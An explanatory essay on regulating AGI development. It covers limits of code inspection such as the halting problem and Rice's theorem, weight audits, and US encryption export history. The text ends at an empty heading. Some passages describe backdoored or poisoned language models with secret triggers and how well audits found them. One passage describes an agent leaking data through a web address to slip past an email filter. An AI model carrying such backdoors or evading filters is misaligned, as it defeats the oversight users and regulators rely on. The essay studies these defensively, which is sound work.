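# Can AGI development be regulated when rules cannot reach every line of code?

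## What it would mean for rules to reach every line of code

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No law has a settled definition of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, found that experts disagree about how to define and measure AGI, whether anyone can build it, and how long that would take. Companies are still trying to build it, and governments have begun to write rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. A regulatory regime consists of binding rules and the institutions that apply and enforce them, in one country or several.

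One objection to any such regime starts from the nature of software. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, change a few lines, and join it to other programs that strangers wrote for other purposes. If a rule has to list or inspect all of that, it looks hopeless before its authors have begun. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A rule binds only what its authors can describe and its enforcers can check.
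2. Developers build AGI out of software.
3. Nobody can describe or check all the relevant software.
4. Therefore no regime can regulate AGI development.

AGI development would be impossible to regulate for this reason only if rules had to cover every piece of software. Bank supervisors regulate banks partly by the size of their assets, without having read all the programs that banks run on. Anyone who argues that AGI development cannot be regulated because there is too much code would also have to explain why rules could not apply to anything else about AI developers.

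People who say that rules cannot reach the code may mean any of three things by "reach". A lawmaker reaches code by writing a description that covers some programs and leaves out others. An inspector reaches it by obtaining and examining it. An analyst reaches it by working out what the program will do when it runs, which no general method can do for every program. Code can be reached in one of these senses but not another. A legislature can ban a piece of malware that none of its members has seen. An inspector can read every line of a program and still fail to foresee its behaviour, and a test driver can learn a good deal about a car's brakes without opening the software that controls them.

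### What developers of AGI work with

Developers build AGI only partly out of software. To make a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, a company's staff collect data, mostly text, and cut it into small units (tokens). Training code feeds the tokens to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next token, and the code measures the error and nudges each number in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Specialised chips repeat this cycle an enormous number of times; the total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. The final numbers, called weights, determine most of what the model can do, and no programmer wrote them. Engineers then surround the model with more software, including a scaffold, which lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps.

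The staff belong on the list too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides staff work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). The models now do some of this work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of the share.

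The core algorithm is short. *microgpt*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in February 2026, presents a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a GPT, the type of model ChatGPT is named after. The file contains the tokenizer, the network, the training loop, the loop that generates text, and the code that calculates how to adjust the weights. Julio's *Demystifying AI* notes that it imports only three standard Python modules. A laptop takes about a minute to train a model with 4,192 weights, which then invents plausible names for people. Commercial models have billions of weights and learn from trillions of tokens, but they use the same core procedure. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. A billion weights, written one per line, would fill five million files the length of his.

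That efficiency takes a lot of code, however. A laboratory that trains on thousands of chips needs software to divide the work among them and to recover when something breaks. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag. A regulator who wanted to control code would therefore face two different problems. The algorithm is too short and too widely known for anyone to withdraw it from circulation, and the codebase around it is too long and changes too often for an outsider to follow.

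AI has made the second problem much worse. Before February 2025 Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase; by May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. The figure for September was above 90 percent, according to the company's stock-market filing, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarised in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by autumn 2025 and 75 percent by spring 2026, with engineers reviewing the result. Fortune (2026) quoted engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who no longer write any code. The companies do not all count the same thing, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the wider industry remains unmeasured.

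The volume of code has grown along with the share written by AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic warned that an earlier, smaller multiple almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. But the number of lines determines how much an inspector has to read. If reading an engineer's daily output took an hour in 2024, it would now take more than a forty-hour week.

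Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it, and an automated Claude reviewer already examines each proposed change. In a retrospective check, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website if it had read every change. That makes the reviewer useful to a company, but it would still have missed roughly two thirds of those bugs, on a codebase whose owner has every reason to want them found.

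### Scherer's account of why AI is hard to regulate in advance

The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) made a related but more careful legal argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He compared AI with the typical public dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology, mass-produced goods and industrial pollution. Those needed expensive sites, and the people who ran them had to be there in person, so officials could easily find out who was creating a risk and where. He argued that AI research and development can lack these advantages for regulators in four ways.

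AI development can be *discreet* because it needs little visible infrastructure. A person can contribute from a garage or a dorm room with an ordinary computer and an internet connection. It can be *diffuse*, with participants far apart and in no common organisation. Scherer found that on one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, and that those who gave a location were spread over four countries. It can be *discrete*, in that people design the components at different times and places without coordinating, and the author of a library often doesn't know who will later use it or in what. It can also be *opaque*, because even the firms that resell a complex AI system may miss a flaw in it. By contrast, mechanics and parts makers understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together.

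The legal philosopher John Danaher restated all this in a post for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He thought diffuseness and opacity were the most serious of the four. Diffuseness worried him because regulating a team scattered over several jurisdictions requires global coordination, and the record on climate change has not been encouraging. He also laid out Scherer's worry about definitions as an explicit argument: if we cannot adequately define what we are regulating, an effective regulatory system will be difficult to construct; we cannot adequately define artificial intelligence; so an effective regulatory system for AI will be difficult to construct.

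Danaher's reply depends on what "adequately" means. Lawmakers already regulate energy, medicine and transport, none of which has precise boundaries. He would let a statute define AI vaguely and too broadly, and leave regulators to decide what deserves their attention. But a broad definition would cover chess programs and video-game opponents, Scherer's own examples of software that nobody needs to regulate, and it would give officials a great deal of discretion. Still, even if one grants both premises, they support only the conclusion that regulation is difficult, which is much weaker than "no regime can".

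Scherer did not think regulation was impossible either. He pointed out that large firms were already buying AI developers (Google paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014) and that, if computing power proved crucial, governments and big corporations might for many years be the only bodies able to build strong AI. The danger would then come from highly visible organisations, as the dangers of the twentieth century had.

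This is roughly what happened at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's fundraising at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the firm's legal name, its chief executive and a San Francisco address, though the address is a private mailbox and the chips are elsewhere. Development on this scale is not discreet, but small projects still are, as Karpathy's laptop script shows. A developer with few staff can also have a lot of influence, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

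Diffuseness has faded for the same reason. One company pays for and directs the training of a frontier model, even if the company uses free software libraries written by people all over the world. Development becomes diffuse again if the developer publishes the weights, because outsiders anywhere can then modify the model. But discreteness seems as strong as ever, since other firms build products on models they did not train, and developers train new models on the output of old ones.

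Two kinds of opacity also persist, secrecy and difficulty interpreting evidence, and they call for different remedies. In autumn 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, received unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. A legislature could lift this secrecy, at least for an official inspector; Scherer had already suggested requiring developers to publish code, or offering tax incentives for openness. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to put it together. A disclosure law would not resolve their uncertainty, because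 these researchers had already seen the evidence.

### Four tests for a regulatory target

A rule can apply to something other than code. A regulatory target is whatever the rule applies to, such as a program, model, system, capability or company. A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a target under the rule, such as an amount of spending. A good target has to pass four tests.

1. People can agree on what the rule covers.
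2. The target tracks the danger.
3. Officials can check it before harm occurs.
4. Developers cannot escape it cheaply.

This discussion of thresholds mostly follows Bommasani and colleagues, who advise lawmakers to choose a quantity that fits the rule's purpose. They also consider how hard the quantity is to measure, when it can first be measured, and whether an outsider can confirm the result. The number of employees is easy to agree on but is a poor guide to danger, since it would exempt a small laboratory with a powerful model and cover a large, old industrial company that is only experimenting with AI. The number of users is closer to the scale of possible harm, but nobody knows it until the product is in use. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but it is a worse guide to risk than the number of users.

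The fourth test is how much effort or money it takes to get around a rule, because a determined developer can get around any of them. Scherer worried that firms would move their AI work abroad if rules at home became too intrusive, but there are easier ways to avoid a rule. Bommasani and colleagues describe a New York AI rule that let each company decide whether it was covered. This led to widespread "null compliance," in which outsiders could not tell whether a company that published no audit had broken the rule or had decided it was out of scope.

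A line of code is a poor target for a rule by these standards, although two people can agree on whether a file contains it. Karpathy's name generator and a frontier training run share a procedure but differ vastly in what they can do. A programmer can also reword a line in a minute without changing the program's behaviour.

### Two senses of "system-level"

People who give up on regulating code often propose regulating at the "system level" instead, a term they use in two senses. In the narrower sense, the system is the whole AI product, including one or more models and the interface, tools, filters and other software that make them usable. Scherer used "AI system" in much this way, but he also included the hardware. In the wider sense, the system also includes the people who use and supervise the product, the firms that make and sell it, and the surroundings in which it operates.

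Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to sort incoming patients by urgency, and a nurse checks each recommendation. If the supplier switches off a safety filter, the product has changed, even though the model's weights have not. If the hospital reassigns the nurse, patients are in more danger even though the product is the same. A rule about products would cover only the supplier's decision, but it would be easier to apply than a rule about how hospitals use them. A supplier can submit a product for testing before release, whereas its use varies between hospitals, keeps changing after release, and is not under any single firm's control.

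## What a regulator can learn by reading a program

If a law gave inspectors every file a developer owns and unlimited time, they could check anything that depends only on a program's text, such as its length, which libraries it loads, or whether it contains a certain instruction. But a regulator mostly wants to know what a program will do when it runs, and two theorems of mathematical logic limit how well any method can determine that.

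### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten and stops at zero, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by assuming that a checker always gives the right answer. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes a program's text as input and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. If the answer is "halts", Contrary loops for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program. A better checker would not help,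 because a programmer could build a new Contrary around it.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But if it is still running after a year, they don't know whether it will ever stop.

### A program that is safe if Goldbach was right

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether each small program written by an AI assistant may run. One rule forbids a single operation. For any program that might never finish, someone can write a second program that runs the first internally and performs the forbidden operation if the first ever finishes. The second program is safe exactly when the first never finishes. A gatekeeper who could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

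Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument about safes to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. To prove this, suppose that a program that runs for ever and does nothing visible lacks the behaviour, and choose another program that has it. Now write a program that first runs the puzzle in silence and then acts like the chosen program. It has the behaviour exactly when the puzzle halts. (If the silent program has the behaviour, the same argument works in reverse.) The theorem applies to "never leaks a customer's data" but not to "contains fewer than a thousand lines", which anyone can check by counting.

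The puzzle can be as ordinary as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3, 8 is 3 + 5). Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through these even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. An inspector could understand every line in a few minutes, but whether the program ever opens the safe depends on whether the conjecture is true. He treated that as an open question in November 2026, with no exception known below 4 × 10¹⁸. He ran a version for up to a million steps, and the test passed it at every cut-off. The test did catch a similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

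A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would clear this program, but its author could then swap in another unsolved problem. The theorems rule out any single method that works on all programs. They don't show that any particular program's behavior can never be determined, and this distinction is important when lawyers cite them.

### What evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle next asks which verdicts a gatekeeper could back with evidence. He imagines two rulebooks, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden ones, in which every entry comes with a finite certificate that a machine can check. For a program that opens the safe, the certificate is the number of steps it takes, and the machine checks it by running the program for that many steps. No system of certificates can cover every program that leaves the safe shut, because the next step might always be the one that opens it. So a gatekeeper can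 confirm every violation of a prohibition, but not every case of compliance.

Confidentiality is harder to check. The rule is that a program's published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. An observer can't confirm compliance by comparing the two reports as they appear, because reports that agree so far may differ later. Some leaks are obvious, such as different first lines, but if one report is merely shorter, the observer can't tell whether that run has stopped or is only slow. An observer also can't confirm either compliance with or violation of a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. Answering a thousand customers doesn't prove that the next one will get an answer, and a customer who is still waiting may get one tomorrow.

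| Rule | Can a gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can a gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps and inputs | Yes, at about the cost of running the program | Yes, at about the cost of running the program |

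Evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record can settle the question, whatever the program does later. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is such a rule, unlike "never act without good reason". But the prohibitions that matter most for AI, such as a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon, are all "never" rules, so evidence of this kind cannot confirm compliance with them.

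Longer rulebooks also leave out some safe programs. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it doesn't certify. That program searches for a certificate of its safety that the rulebook would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so the rulebook accepts none, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. Adding an entry for it creates a new rulebook, which leaves out another safe program built the same way.

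### Time limits and random programs

One objection is that no real program runs for ever. The Ethereum blockchain, for instance, caps the computation each transaction may use. If programs may run for at most an hour, a gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sandbox, where it can do no damage, and see whether it opens the safe.

Reading a program's code can sometimes show what it will do faster than running it would. But a checker that is always faster must answer "don't know" for some programs or be wrong about them, because a program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the question is what the program will do within an hour, any prediction it gets from the checker with time left to act will be wrong. Limiting the program's memory doesn't help much, because there are still too many possible states to check one by one. A program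 with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ different states, so 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

To see how often this matters, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of these could be detected almost immediately. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test 2.9 percent, and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program at all eleven lengths.

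The confidentiality test still wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on the programs' length, no matter how far beyond 64 steps it ran. He examined the programs rejected at the longer limits and found that every one published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds.

He concludes that the obstacle is adversarial and seldom arises by chance. He also warns that strings of random instructions are a poor guide to the code that deployed AI systems write. Unlike a random program, a program submitted for approval comes from a company that wants it to pass. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) notes that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat an emissions test. The software did this by behaving differently during the test, which required no unsolved mathematics.

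### What the theorems leave to a regulator

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, where he argues that no algorithm can certify AGI as safe "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An AGI, he reasons, must be able to carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem rules out a universal verifier. A fixed system on finite hardware can be checked in principle, but in the worst case the check takes too long to be practical. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will keep the safety property. Using a second AGI as supervisor raises the same question about the supervisor.

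The argument depends mostly on its three adverbs, but no public authority promises verdicts that are always right, cover every possible case and arrive quickly. The conclusion also doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, which concerns procedures that sort all programs. Engineers may still be able to prove things about a particular program, and Kroll and colleagues point out that researchers have verified entire operating systems. The argument about self-modification is more useful in practice, because it suggests that an approval should cover one version of a system and lapse when the developer changes the system or the system changes itself.

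A regulator can also stop trying to judge every program correctly and put the burden of proof on the applicant. Pérez-Acle shows that this works when the regulator has a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. The checker for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works like this. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

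A list of approved programs can exclude honest applicants whose programs are safe. In an exhaustive survey of tiny machines, Pérez-Acle tried the crudest possible list, which admits only machines that contain no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A frontier developer would have a serious complaint about being excluded this way, but the harm would be economic. Drug companies, similarly, have no right to sell a harmless drug if they can't show that it is harmless.

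Another approach is to check a program's actions one at a time instead of predicting them all. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an AI agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that looks for sensitive data in outgoing emails. The agent can still leak the data by writing it into a web address and opening the page. McCann would let the program act only by submitting a structured request ("send this email to this address"), which a single checkpoint would grant or refuse. The checkpoint can decide whether the program has permission to send email without knowing what the program will do next.

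This avoids Rice's theorem but makes writing the policy the hard part. A checkpoint can easily confirm that an agent is allowed to send email, but confirming that a particular email is not part of a fraud is much harder. McCann accepts that a system built this way would enforce a bad policy just as reliably as a good one.

Regulators can also accept statistical evidence, as they often do elsewhere. If a thousand randomly chosen trials produce no violations, an inspector can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 percent, so long as the trials resemble real use. A system that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to 3,000 violations daily. The figure also doesn't apply if the software can detect a trial, or if users search for requests that cause a violation.

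### Why published source code settles so little

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They were responding to the many legal scholars who wanted transparency in computer systems that pick people for tax audits, visas and police attention, which often meant publishing the code.

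Experts can miss flaws when they read source code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It remained there for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. Source code also doesn't fully determine what a program does, since the same line can behave quite differently with another version of a library. Publishing the code can also do harm, for example by showing tax evaders what auditors look for.

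A reader of published code also cannot tell whether it is the code that ran. The US State Department, for example, awards some visas by lottery. If the lottery program draws new random numbers each time it runs, nobody can reproduce the draw. A corrupt official could then rerun it until a favoured applicant won, and even perfect knowledge of the source code would not expose this.

They propose designing the evidence in from the start. Before an agency knows who the applicants are, it can publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. When it later reveals the rule, anyone can check that it has not changed. Related techniques let the agency prove that it applied the same rule to everyone while keeping parts of the rule secret. Programmers can also write software together with a mathematical proof that it has certain properties whatever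 its input, and a user's computer can check the proof before running the program. The aviation industry uses methods of this kind for some of its software. These methods are expensive, and much easier to apply while a program is being written than afterwards.

A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be incomplete, unlawful or foolish. Kroll and colleagues accept this and add that laws are often vague on purpose, while specifications have to be exact, so people still have to argue about whether a specification matches the law.

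Kroll (2018) later went further in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calling inscrutability a choice. He argues that whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and must have had reasons. In his view, policy should make them disclose those reasons and their assumptions, and should treat the use of inadequate technology as malpractice. He grants that mathematical limits exist but thinks designers can work around them.

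This argument is persuasive for a credit-scoring system, which has one purpose. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the developer does not know most of the purposes it will serve. Still, a developer who releases such a model has also decided that it is safe enough, and a regulator can ask why. AI developers have begun to answer with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

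### Weights are not source code

An inspector learns even less from the source code of a language model. Kroll and colleagues had already observed that the code of a machine-learning system shows the learning method but not the rule it has learned. Karpathy's 200-line file would run just as well if someone replaced its list of names with a list of explosives. The code that runs a commercial model multiplies numbers in a fixed order, and the same code can run a harmless model or a sabotaged one.

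A language model differs from ordinary code in its weights, which are hard to check mainly because there are far too many inputs to try. Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁴ different prompts of only ten tokens. The weights also lack what helps people read ordinary code, such as named variables, comments and separate modules for separate jobs. The halting problem matters less here, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token, so that step always finishes. The problem returns if a scaffold lets the model write and run programs.

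Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make up for this by finding the parts of a network that cause particular behaviour. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier language models could do some of the reading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first wrote the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Two models then translated those weights into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was a designed program that used only 4 percent of its weights.

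Trained networks were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole and gave Astra its weights. Astra identified the nine holes and the game, but wrongly reported that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player must choose the "do nothing" action to hit the mole. A person can also see the holes in a simple heat map of the first layer. An auditor needs to know what a network does with its inputs, and Astra mostly missed that.

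The same team trained pairs of small language models, one clean and one poisoned so that a secret keyword made it produce gibberish. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. It picked out the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the poisoning came from extra training afterwards, though the second result could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did. It was also told that one model in each pair was poisoned, while a real inspector usually gets one model and no such hint.

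Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied a case closer to that situation. A company has a model it trusts and receives an updated version from a supplier. The update may contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off; here it made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script compared the two sets of weights and made a one-page list of the words that the update affected most. A language model read the page together with a description of what the update was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, and described the hidden change correctly in all 40.

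That is impressive for a method that never runs the model on a prompt, but a regulator should be careful with it. If one update in a thousand had a backdoor, those error rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every backdoor found. The method caught none of the 12 backdoored updates that changed a single character of the address, and none of the 48 that came as adapters, which are small sets of added weights that many suppliers use. Bulut also tried a check that takes little computation, running both versions of the model on six example tasks and comparing their outputs. With that check, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The models had only 270 million weights, and he did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

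Research on larger models also uses data from running them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained one language model to answer questions about the intermediate numbers inside another as it processed a prompt. The trained model recovered information that the other had been trained to conceal. Ordinary prompting can still reveal more than examining a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an auditing agent various tools and measured how often it identified behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. The best tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs worked better than those that examined its internals, although the internal tools helped with some models.

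In all these experiments, researchers plant the behaviour that the auditor then looks for. This makes scoring possible, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success carries over to behaviour that arises naturally in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, found that researchers often cannot tell whether the mechanism they have identified is sufficient or just one of several producing the same behaviour. Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism remains a largely unsolved problem, even when anyone can download the weights, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026).

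An inspector who finds a suspicious mechanism therefore has good grounds to demand more tests or delay a release, but finding nothing is only weak evidence of safety. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) warns that explanations produced for an audit could give false confidence. Access to the weights is more reliable for the simpler task of checking that a company is still running the model it submitted for testing. A regulator can keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the submitted model and later compare it with that of the model in use.

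## How the United States tried to control encryption code

A government can require licences for a whole class of software without predicting what each program will do. The United States did so with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depended on intercepting foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would make those communications unreadable. Until late 1996 the State Department therefore regulated encryption software as a munition, under the same rules as weapons.

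### What the rules covered

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which already licensed exports of civilian goods with military uses. Encryption software came under entry 5D002 on the department's list of controlled items. The entry covered both source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the 0s and 1s that a processor runs. Exporters generally needed a licence for every country except Canada, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (6th Cir. 2000).

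Officials also used key length to decide which programs to restrict. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities, after a quick review. At the end of 1996 the government began to allow 56-bit keys, which have about 65,000 times as many possibilities, if the company promised to build a way for officials to recover the key. It dropped that condition two years later. Key length was easy to check, and it tracked how hard a message would be to break, which was the government's concern.

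The test for granting a licence was much vaguer. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) records. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could appeal within the department but not to a court.

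### Paper, disks and the internet

Posting encryption software online counted as exporting it, unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed source code was exempt, but the same text on a floppy disk was not. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, and in June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified them. Officials replied that four of his five programs fell under 5D002. He could export the printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it included 5D002 software.

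The exemption for print made much of the rule ineffective. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Customs officials investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally mail to Europe. Volunteers there later scanned the printed code of a newer version, corrected the scanning errors, and compiled a working program.

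### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described his method in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the right to free speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

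The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. A Ninth Circuit panel rejected this argument by two votes to one. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection as speech because it also has a practical function. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Under such a scheme, officials must decide quickly, applicants must have prompt access to a court, and the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to stop publication. The Commerce rules failed to meet at least the first two requirements. The judges limited their ruling to source code and gave no opinion on object code.

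In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The judges did not decide whether national security outweighed free speech in this case.

Neither man won a lasting ruling against the export rules. The dates below for Bernstein's case come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

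| Date | Court | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | District court, *Bernstein* | Source code is speech | The case went ahead |
| December 1996 | District court, *Bernstein* | The State Department's licensing scheme is an unconstitutional prior restraint | Encryption had just moved to Commerce, so Bernstein amended his complaint |
| August 1997 | District court, *Bernstein* | The Commerce rules are also an unconstitutional prior restraint | The judge suspended her order during the appeal |
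| May 1999 | Appeals court panel, *Bernstein* | Upheld the August 1997 decision | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, then sent it back in April 2000 because the rules had changed |
| April 2000 | Appeals court, *Junger* | The First Amendment protects source code | The court sent the case back for a judge to consider the new rules |
| July 2003 | District court, *Bernstein* | Bernstein has no standing to challenge the new rules | The case closed |

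Lawyers often cite *Bernstein* for the idea that code is speech, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion less than five months after issuing it. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) had called the opinion's survival "a huge 'if'". *Junger* is the better authority, though it resolves fewer questions.

### The retreat of 1999 and 2000

The White House announced in September 1999 that it would loosen the controls, and Commerce published the new rules in January 2000. Companies could sell most retail encryption products abroad with keys of any length, after a single technical review. Authors could post freely available source code without waiting for permission if they told the government where to find it. Exports to embargoed countries were still prohibited. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, because American software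 firms had also complained for years that they were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell stronger products.

### What the rules could describe and what they could contain

People often conclude from this history that the government could neither define the software it wanted to control nor stop it from spreading, but the evidence for the first claim is weak. Commerce classified Junger's programs in 22 days, and neither side in his case seems to have had trouble telling what the rule covered. Officials did not have to solve the halting problem, because the rule depended on the type of program, not on everything the program might do.

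Bernstein had written Snuffle partly to expose one of the difficult cases at the edges of the rules. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short code of fixed length. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption program. Its source code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. A rule about AI would face the same problem if a developer combined a model the rule didn't cover with a scaffold that made the model much more capable.

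Containing the code was a far bigger problem. Snuffle's source code filled less than four printed pages, and anyone who had a copy of an encryption program could run it on an ordinary computer. The controls still had some effect, mainly on people and companies who obeyed them. Netscape, for example, shipped a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. The Ninth Circuit panel also found evidence that cryptographers had begun to censor themselves. A few years' delay in the spread of strong encryption may have been useful to an agency that wanted to keep reading ordinary foreign traffic, but the rules could not keep strong encryption from a determined foreign government or criminal.

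Officials can define what a rule covers fairly well for AI too, since they can describe a class of models by how developers made them. Whether containment fails again depends on what the rule tries to contain. Karpathy's short training program would be as hard to keep in one country as Snuffle. Training a frontier model is easier to contain because it requires thousands of scarce chips, which nobody can download. But someone who copies the finished weights avoids the cost of training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, although running a model of that size takes much more memory than an ordinary laptop has. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares controlling the creation of models while their weights are public to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online".

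The comparison understates the problem because weights are closer to the factory's finished product than to its blueprints, and a buyer of blueprints still has to build something. But the comparison applies only after publication. Until then, the weights may exist only on machines the developer controls, which was never true of PGP. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

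### Export controls on model weights

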